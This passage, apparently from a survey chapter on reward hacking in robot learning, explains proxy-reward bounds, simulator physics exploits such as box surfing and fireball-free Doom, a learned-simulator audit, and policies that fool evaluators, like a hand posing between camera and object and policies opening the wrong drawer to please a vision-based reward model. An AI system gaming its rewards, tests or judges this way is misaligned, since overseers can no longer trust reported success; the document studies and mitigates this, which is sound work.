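Under ordinary driving, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward is about 0.79. Blocked ramps are so rare that they barely affect it. But they earn the highest proxy reward, so a strong learner keeps the ramp blocked permanently, and the two rewards diverge.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each situation and action, square the new policy's share of time and divide by the base policy's share, then add up the results and subtract 1. Always blocking the ramp gives 1²/0.01 − 1 = 99, while easing congestion gives only 0.36. They proved that

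(*T*(π) − *T*(base))/σ_T ≥ (1/*r*) × [ (*P*(π) − *P*(base))/σ_P − √((1 − *r*²)χ²) ]

Here *P* and *T* are average rewards per step, and σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The bound increases with the proxy reward and includes a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, which shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

Since the designer can't see the true reward, the method is to train on the part of the bound that the designer can estimate:

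*P*(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − *r*²)

In the traffic example λ is 0.62, and the penalty reverses the ranking:

| | Ordinary driving | Always blocking | Easing congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Proxy reward after the penalty | 0.03 | −4.20 | 0.25 |
| Average true reward | −0.04 | −5.00 | 0.56 |

The bound guarantees that easing congestion raises the true reward by at least 0.31. The actual gain is 0.60.

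Nobody can list every situation a real robot meets, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's experience from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate χ². They compared this with a more common penalty, which measures only whether the two policies would choose similar actions in the same situation. That penalty can miss slow drift. For example, a glucose policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

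The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
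| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits prevented the collapse in every task. It achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the COVID task.

These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. In traffic, a quarter of that strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The formula for λ doesn't help much in choosing the strength, because calculating *r* also requires the true reward.

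Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given *r*. Write *p* for the proxy's gain over the base policy, divided by σ_P. Their guaranteed gain, in units of σ_T, is

*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²)

For easing congestion, this raises the guarantee from 0.31 to 0.44. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when *p*² exceeds (1 − *r*²)χ², so the new one guarantees a larger improvement but applies to no more policies than the old one. Liu and colleagues also found that the second network in the original method had too little training, and that its policies still entered situations the base policy never visits. More training reduced this. They still had to search for a value of *r*, and write that there is no principled way to choose it.

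For robots, the main difficulty is that neither guarantee covers a policy that does something the base policy never does. If the base policy for a six-legged robot always walks upright, the penalty treats both walking on its elbows and any useless trick performed upside down as infinitely far from the base policy. It therefore blocks unfamiliar behaviour whether that behaviour is a skill or gaming.

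### Screening each new experience

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tried a method that decides which new experiences a learner stores, without tying the robot to a base policy. It works with learners that train repeatedly on stored experience.

The method first trains a network to predict rewards, using data that contains no hacking. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the software makes two copies of the learner. It trains one with the new experience and one without it, then runs both and scores them with

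predicted rewards for *n* steps + γⁿ × estimated return after that

where the predicted rewards are discounted as usual. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards the experience and restarts the trial. A large surprise reward therefore doesn't count in its own favour, because the scores come from what the networks had learned before it.

If every score is within ε of the true return, the method always rejects an experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 5, and the true return is 100 for the copy without the experience and 88 for the copy with it. The first copy scores at least 95 and the second at most 93, so the software rejects the experience. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up over many accepted experiences.

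Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated bodies, after adding a false bonus to each:

| Body | Intended task | What triggers the false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | Reach a target with little effort | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged body | Move forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed, imitating an overloaded motion sensor |
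| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Run forward | Running fast with the front close to the ground, imitating a faulty speed sensor |

Random movement rarely triggers these bonuses, so it supplied the clean starting data. Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learner pursued the bonuses. With screening, it performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, though its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower. Training with screening took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah.

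Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they stopped updating the reward predictor after the random-movement phase and trained the policy on its predictions without screening. This method also matched the learner trained on the true reward on all three bodies, so the robot experiments don't show that screening is necessary. It had slightly more bad runs, including one on Ant where the policy exploited errors in the predictor and the policy's true performance collapsed. The best evidence for screening comes from a small grid world, where removing screening led to hacking.

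The tests also favoured the method in other ways. The researchers scored the two copies in the real simulator, while a robot learning outside simulation would need an accurate model of its surroundings. The starting data also contained none of the false bonuses. If a flaw is part of the everyday reward, the predictor learns it too, and the method allows behaviour that exploits it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat that circles for targets, and recommend better reward design for such cases, including potential-based shaping.

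They also checked whether a penalty like Laidlaw and colleagues' could have worked in four grid worlds. In one grid world, no penalty strength ranked the best policy above both the hacking policy and the cautious starting policy in any of the ten runs. They did not make this comparison on the three robot bodies.

### Whether a particular learner finds the flaw

These definitions and bounds describe which policies exist and how bad they could be, but they rarely predict whether a given training run will produce one of them.

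In Pan and colleagues' experiments, many policies never exploited the flawed reward they were trained on, even though others trained on the same reward did. For five of the proxy rewards, one of the researchers labelled policies of different sizes as acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. With the speed proxy on the highway ramp, 7 of 23 policies were problematic, compared with 9 of 12 for another traffic proxy.

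Luck also matters. The ordinary learner on Reacher usually found the false bonus when the target happened to fall inside the region that triggered it. An engineer who tested the arm before then would have seen it reach for targets as intended.

Spotting a bad policy after training is also hard without the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Random guessing would score 50%, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

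A reward can look safe for a long time before a better learner exploits its flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Zhang, Rajan and colleagues tuned the training settings for HalfCheetah, already a widely studied benchmark. The simulated robot learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

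## Policies that exploit errors in simulated physics

A simulator exploit is behaviour that succeeds only because the simulated physics is wrong or incomplete. For example, the simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground moved forward only because of a bug. A policy can therefore earn a well-designed reward and still be useless if it was trained in a simulator with incorrect physics.

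### How simulators approximate physics

A simulator moves a robot forward in small jumps of time. At each jump it adds up the forces on every body, updates the speeds, and moves the bodies to new positions. Doing this quickly for thousands of robots requires shortcuts. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, review the common ones:

| | In a typical simulator | On a real robot |
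|---|---|---|
| Contact | Bodies touch at single points, or a stiff spring pushes them apart | Materials deform under pressure |
| Friction | A simple limit on the sideways force | Friction changes with sliding speed, and surfaces stick, slip and separate |
| Links and joints | Perfectly rigid, with ideal joints | Links bend and vibrate, and joints have some play |
| Motor force | Full torque is always available | Torque drops when the battery voltage drops |
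| Time | Jumps | Continuous |

Even the jumps in time can create energy from nothing. Suppose a simulator treats the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, and a foot weighing 1 kg lands on it. The simulator uses jumps of *h* = 0.001 seconds and the simplest update rule, which calculates each new position and speed from the old ones. Each jump then multiplies the energy of the foot and spring by

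1 + (stiffness/mass) × *h*² = 1.01

The foot stays on the ground for about 31 time steps, so it leaves with 1.01³¹, or about 1.36, times the energy it arrived with. A real foot would lose energy. Making the steps a tenth as long reduces the gain to about 3%, but the simulation then takes ten times as long to run. Practical simulators have smaller errors because they use better update rules and add damping, but greater accuracy still makes them slower.

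In this simulator, an error in the physics gives the robot extra energy each time it stamps its feet. Training will reinforce stamping if it raises the reward, because the learning algorithm cannot distinguish reward gained through the error from reward gained through good technique.

A policy can exploit simulator errors even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 1,000 gaits would all reach 1 m/s on the real robot, and the simulator misjudges the speed of each by a random amount, typically 0.05 m/s. The gait with the highest score will appear to reach about 1.16 m/s. Training keeps that gait, so it selects the largest error in the robot's favour.

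### How accurate a simulator would have to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy performs better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. As with rewards, almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable if the robot may use any stochastic policy.

When a robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is almost always an imperfect reward that is safe to train on, but there is no such guarantee for simulators.

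Since small disagreements may not matter, the paper also works out how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large ones. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Write ε for the largest disagreement the designer will accept, measured in return, and δ for the largest share of probability that the simulator ever assigns to the wrong next states. The simulator and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

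1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps the policy plans ahead. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the highest possible return is also 100. To rule out disagreements larger than 10, δ must be below 10/100² = 0.001. Keeping that same limit while planning twice as far ahead requires a simulator four times as accurate.

This guarantee is of little direct use for robots. It assumes a finite number of possible states, and δ is 1 for any deterministic simulator that gets the next state even slightly wrong. But it shows why a simulator that looks accurate over a few steps can still produce a poor policy when planning extends hundreds of steps ahead.

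### Hide-and-seek

The best-known simulator exploits come from a hide-and-seek game at OpenAI. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) tested whether competition alone would teach simulated players to use tools.

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The physics came from MuJoCo, a widely used simulator. Each player was a sphere that could push itself in any direction, turn, and grab a nearby object. A player could also lock an object in place, and only that player's team could unlock it.

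At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects. Both teams learned by playing against each other, using the same algorithm that trained MicroDuck.

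| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

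Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders' defence against ramps to be the last new strategy, but they then saw another, which they call box surfing. A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, and rode it across the arena to the hiders' shelter.

In the game, a player could move a box while standing on it and holding it. A movement command applied a force directly to the player's body, whether or not the player was touching the ground, and nothing received an equal push in the other direction. Because the player was holding the box, the force moved both of them. A real person can't do this, because someone standing on a crate can push forward only by pushing the crate backward, and the two forces cancel.

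The researchers did not correct the physics, and the hiders learned to defend themselves by locking the boxes. To prevent surfing, a designer could make the movement force work only when the player is touching something, and apply the opposite force to whatever the player is standing on.

According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The fault was in how MuJoCo handles contact. Simulators that use a spring force to push overlapping bodies apart must first let them overlap a little, so a hard enough push may have forced the ramp through. In a simpler version of the game, a team lost reward if it took an object out of the arena. Such a penalty removes the incentive to use the trick but doesn't fix the contact error.

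Seekers also launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to a list of exploits from OpenAI that the technology news site Packt Hub reproduced.

An earlier exploit relied on the endless floor in the first versions of the game, not on an error in the simulated forces. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then ran backwards without stopping, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but OpenAI's list describes endless running as a rare outcome.

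The researchers stopped hiders from running away behind boxes by adding walls and a penalty of 10 for leaving an 18-metre square. But in some later tests without walls, hiders did this again, and only two of the six strategies appeared.

Not every surprise in these experiments was an exploit. In another version of the game, where hiders had to protect food from seekers, they used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Real players could use the same strategy, so it doesn't depend on a simulator error. Box surfing does depend on one, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted exploits, though they also count it as one of the six stages of learning.

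### Simulators that are neural networks

Researchers now train some policies inside a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. This learned simulator can be faster than one that calculates the physics, and nobody has to write the equations. But its predictions are reliable only for situations similar to those in the recordings.

In the classic case, from *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network on recordings of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and then trained a policy entirely inside the network's simulation of the game. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game.

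Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the network's predictions more random. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100:

| Randomness setting | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies with nearly perfect scores in the simulator did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting only by testing in the real game.

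### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

In November 2026, independent researcher Joyjeet Singh completed a much more detailed study of the same problem on a walking robot, the four-legged ANYmal D. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for that robot. The model's creators had released their code, one trained simulator, and a recording of 10,000 rows, each with the robot's state and commands at one moment. The recording covers 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls.

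Singh rebuilt the simulator from the code, trained new copies on this recording, and trained walking policies inside them. Singh then tested the policies in a conventional physics model of the robot, built by hand in MuJoCo. In this model, a walking policy from the original researchers fell in 1 of 80 trials, so a competent policy can walk in it.

| Policy trained in | Average return inside the learned simulator | Trials with a fall in MuJoCo |
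|---|---|---|
| The released simulator | 2.07 | 10% |
| Singh's three rebuilt simulators | 3.79 to 5.13 | 100% |

The policies with the highest scores in training were the ones that always fell. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined trials ended in a fall, which is one trial at most. In MuJoCo, the same policies fell in all 80 trials. (The released simulator's policies were not reliable either. In the larger study that followed, they fell in 37% of trials.)

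The main cause was probably the lack of falls in the recording, which was used to train the separate network that predicts when a simulated trial ends in a fall. Singh also gave the rebuilt simulators the true states leading up to real falls, and they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds no more than 12% of the time.

With no penalty for falling, the policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy. The figure was 1.9 for the policy trained in the released simulator. The policies were also trained on many walking speeds and turns that the recording did not include, and only about 13% of the commands were close to a recorded one.

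These results don't show that the published method fails. Singh had 0.13% of the data reported for that method, and the three rebuilt simulators lacked a safeguard that a later version uses. That version trains five predictors and reduces the reward when their predictions disagree, which should keep the policy away from unfamiliar states. When Singh added the safeguard, one policy stood still and another fell in every trial.

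### What happens on a physical robot

A simulator exploit stops working on a physical robot because the error it depends on exists only in the simulator. For example, a real robot can't surf on a box without pushing on something. This failure makes simulator exploits easier to discover than many faults in the reward. A humanoid that twists its waist because nothing in the reward discourages it will also twist on a real floor, and its scores will still look fine.

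Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring a policy that exploits simulator errors to a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The robot may also fail only partway through a movement. For example, a robot whose policy learned to jump with full motor torque may take off normally on a fresh battery but fall short on a weak one.

Engineers can catch some exploits earlier by running the policy in a second simulator, as Singh did. An exploit that depends on how one program handles contact is unlikely to work in a program that handles it differently. But a second simulator can't reveal a mistake common to both, such as leaving out the battery, which few simulators model.

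Reports of such failures on real robots are hard to find, perhaps because papers usually leave out failed attempts.

### Measuring the robot and varying the simulator

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers measure properties of the real robot, such as joint friction and the delay between a command and the movement, and set the simulator to match.

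This corrects wrong numbers but can't add physics that the simulator leaves out. No friction value would have prevented box surfing, because the error was in how the movement force worked. The measurements also go out of date as parts wear and temperatures change. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that settings tuned for one simulator may not work in another. Teams can become tied to a simulator because of the effort they have spent matching it to their robot.

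Another remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training, as was done for MicroDuck. A gait that works only at one level of friction will fail in most copies of the simulator, so training eliminates it. The extra randomness in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned simulator worked in a similar way. Varying the settings can also teach a policy to adapt to conditions as it encounters them.

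Varying a simulation's settings does not remove an error that every copy shares. In Baker and colleagues' tests, all six strategies, including box surfing, appeared only in the runs with randomly placed walls. Those walls changed the arena's layout but left the faulty movement force the same in every game.

Too much variation also makes policies cautious, since a robot that must be ready for ice will walk slowly on carpet. Morgenstein and colleagues say that the method has fallen out of favour for this reason and that teams now prefer careful measurement. That may be true of some humanoid companies but not of the whole field, since Singh and Makhabel still used the method in 2026.

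### Showing the simulator more failures

If a learned simulator never predicts falls because its training data contains none, the obvious remedy is to add some. Singh tried this by generating 6 million new steps in MuJoCo. About 55% came from the original researchers' reliable policy, and the rest came from the less reliable policies in the earlier tests and from noisy or random movements.

The new simulators predicted the robot's motion well, but no policy trained in them walked. In one simulator, the policy learned to end each trial as soon as it began. To keep policies from exploiting simulator errors, the reward included a penalty for disagreement among the simulator's five predictors. They disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy could game the reward by cutting trials short.

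This result doesn't show that data on failures is useless, because Singh later found two mistakes in the experiment. The training gave too little weight to some important quantities, such as body tilt, and it was so short that it used only a tenth to a fifth of the data.

Singh's last experiment showed more clearly that a simulator can become more accurate and still produce worse policies. It started from the released simulator, which had produced walking policies, and trained it further on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 adjusted copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. With the original training settings, as few as 20 rounds of adjustment ruined a working simulator.

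Tests of a simulator's predictions use recorded movements, which usually come from a competent policy. A policy in training makes many movements that a competent one never would, and the tests do not measure whether the simulator predicts those correctly.

Singh found a better test, which was to run the original researchers' policy inside each simulator and measure how well it followed its commands. This ranked the simulators in nearly the same order as the quality of the policies trained in them, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. But the test needs a policy that already walks, which a team with a new robot won't have. It may also have measured only how much each simulator differed from the original, since all of them were modified copies of it.

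### Whether a simulator can be too realistic

Morgenstein and colleagues, most of whom work at the humanoid company Apptronik, argue that a highly realistic simulator can stop a policy from learning at all. In their account, a policy starts training by sending nearly random target positions to the joints. On a light robot, this causes a rapid stutter that soon develops into steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up, and random targets then require more torque than the motors can produce.

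The problem is worse for larger robots. If every dimension of a robot is multiplied by *c*, its weight and motor torque grow by a factor of *c*³, but the joint stiffness it needs grows by *c*⁴ because it depends on weight times limb length. Doubling a robot's dimensions therefore multiplies the stiffness it needs by 16 but its torque by only 8. Engineers can lower the stiffness to make learning easier, but then the simulator no longer matches the robot.

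One solution is to use two simulators. Researchers first trained a policy for Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, in a simplified simulator with soft joints, no joint friction, no delays, and no limits on torque or speed. At the same time, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a second policy in a realistic simulator, rewarding it for matching the predicted poses. The second policy walked on the physical robot without further training.

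The second policy copies only the first policy's poses, and it has to reach them with realistic motors. Without torque limits, the first policy might exploit the simulator by learning a movement that needs impossible strength, but the second could not reproduce that movement and would earn less reward.

The method could therefore filter out some exploits, but Morgenstein and colleagues did not test this. Their short position paper has a single example. It gives no figures for how well Apollo walked and no comparison with a policy trained in the realistic simulator from the start. The argument about torque is convincing for large robots, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much the method helps.

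### Training without a simulator

A robot that learns entirely in the real world can't exploit simulated physics, but it can still exploit anything in its surroundings that the designers forgot about. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell showed this in a 2002 experiment with electronic circuits.

Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to use an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The algorithm worked on a physical board whose switches could connect transistors in many ways. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded any output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

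One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping around. The metal tracks on the board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory instead of producing its own signal.

The score was partly at fault because it measured the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. A longer test would have rejected this circuit. But the researchers had also assumed, without stating it, that the signal would come from the circuit itself. That would have been true in a simulation of the board, which contains no neighbouring computers unless someone adds them, but on a real board the algorithm could use signals from those computers.

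Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in hardware can "exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". The same should apply to a robot that learns in a laboratory. For example, it might learn to brace itself against a safety cable or to steer by a lamp that is always in the same place, and either strategy would stop working if someone moved the robot elsewhere.

No comparable case on a physical robot seems to be well documented. Of the six exploited environments that Dharna and colleagues describe, only the radio was in hardware. The tokamak controller that used coils meant for another purpose is similar, but a tokamak isn't a robot. One likely reason for the lack of robot cases is that most legged robots do their trial and error in simulation, so they have little chance to encounter the quirks of a real room.

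## Judges and tests that report success when the skill is absent

An evaluator is the person, program or learned model that judges whether a behaviour succeeded. It can be wrong even when the designers have the right goal and the physics is accurate. For example, a camera may not show whether a hand is holding a cup, and a test score averaged over all joints may hide an error in the one that matters.

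### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a reward for them. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one from each pair.

A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to the clip's score. If two clips score *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

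exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the person compares new clips as the policy improves.

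The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward.

The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting policies avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to very long rallies.

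### A hand that only appeared to grasp

In another task from the same project, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

A hand holding an object can look the same from one camera as a hand between the camera and the object. If people rate the two equally, the reward model learns to score them equally. As with the Lego arm's flip, training probably found the illusion first because it is much easier than a real grasp. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but a policy can do this without any information about the person watching.

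The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. They did not change the learning algorithm. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often the illusion occurred or how well the hand grasped afterwards.

### Vision models as judges

Researchers now often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public collections. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 50%.

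Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 77%, but no model scored above 60% on assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts have made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

Automated judges can score failures too high and successes too low. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

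### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a policy trains on such judgments. Its main reward model was Robometer, a published model that takes eight frames of a recording and the instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded.

The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator's exact positions, which Robometer never receives.

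The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it on different rewards and tested them all from the same 512 starting conditions:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23% | 26% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31% | 16% |

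The starting policy, the learning algorithm and the amount of training were the same in each case, so the difference comes from the reward.

### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model scores successes above failures, and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

If someone picks one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is an opening of the wrong drawer, the figure is only 54%, little better than a coin toss. But only 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind. The other 352 mostly achieved little and were easy to recognise, with a figure of 91.4%, so they dominate the average:

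(72 × 53.9% + 352 × 91.4%) / 424 = 85%

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of action in the instruction, but not on which object it names. When Luo and colleagues rescored the drawer recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When they changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, recordings of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than recordings of the top drawer opening.

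The success rate rose because successes and wrong-drawer openings both scored well above the average attempt. Suppose training raises the average score while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to where it started. In theory, each attempt's probability under the best policy is its original probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the attempt's score, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 100%. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average.

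The table applies this formula to the average score of each outcome, with 1/β set to 2, which roughly reproduces the measured drop in other failures:

| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Multiplied by | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 3.6 | 30% | 27% |
| Opened the upper drawer instead | 0.61 | 14% | 3.4 | 23% | 25% |
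| Other failure | about 0.18 | 69% | 1.4 | 47% | 48% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores slightly less than success, but it becomes more common because it mostly replaces attempts that score much lower.

Stronger optimisation can make the success rate fall instead. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector that chose which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed into the policy. For this policy, Robometer scored wrong-drawer openings above successes. In one run, successes fell from 12 of 64 attempts to 4, while wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice this drop, but not the milder case where the policy seems to be improving.

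### Checking a reward model before training

Engineers can test a reward model without a training run. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. The model fails if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

For the drawer, they could replace any attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. A second task, stacking cubes, needed a different comparison. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube.

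Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube it was. With the decoy in that position and nearly the same red as the target, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. A blue decoy was easier to tell apart. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before training | After training on Robometer |
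|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, training with both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Luo and colleagues used the test in nine studies across both tasks, and it gave the right answer in all of them. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Where no simulator can supply the labels, a person can supply them by watching the videos.

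The test works only when someone has named the failure in advance and the starting policy already produces it sometimes. It would have caught the grasping illusion only if the researchers had labeled near-grasps separately and the untrained hand had produced some.

### Putting the other objects back

When the robot moves the wrong object, the attempt still scores well because the recording shows something moving in the right way. Luo and colleagues wrote software that removes this misleading motion. After each attempt, it restores the simulator to each of the eight recorded moments, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders new frames for Robometer to score.

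If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show an arm beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the repaired reward passes the test.

Training with the re-rendered reward raised correct stacks from 19% to 82% and eliminated decoy stacks in all three runs, in the arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%. On the drawer task, it worked about as well as training on the drawer's true opening. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames without resetting the objects, the policies stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts, so the improvement came from the resetting.

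Another, simpler repair gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because opening one drawer usually nudges the others. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but 85 of those successes broke the rule and received no reward. Training on this reward cut successes to 25 of 512.

Re-rendering allows such nudges, but it also hides real side effects. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass would be upright again in the new frames and the robot would not be penalized. The method also needs a simulator that can restore earlier moments, so a robot learning entirely in the real world could not use it in this form.

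### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, with a real cabinet and cameras arranged to match the simulation. The policies received no further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials:

| Reward used in simulation | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
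| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than those trained on the true opening (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 points). The success rates of the three trained groups were too close to tell apart.

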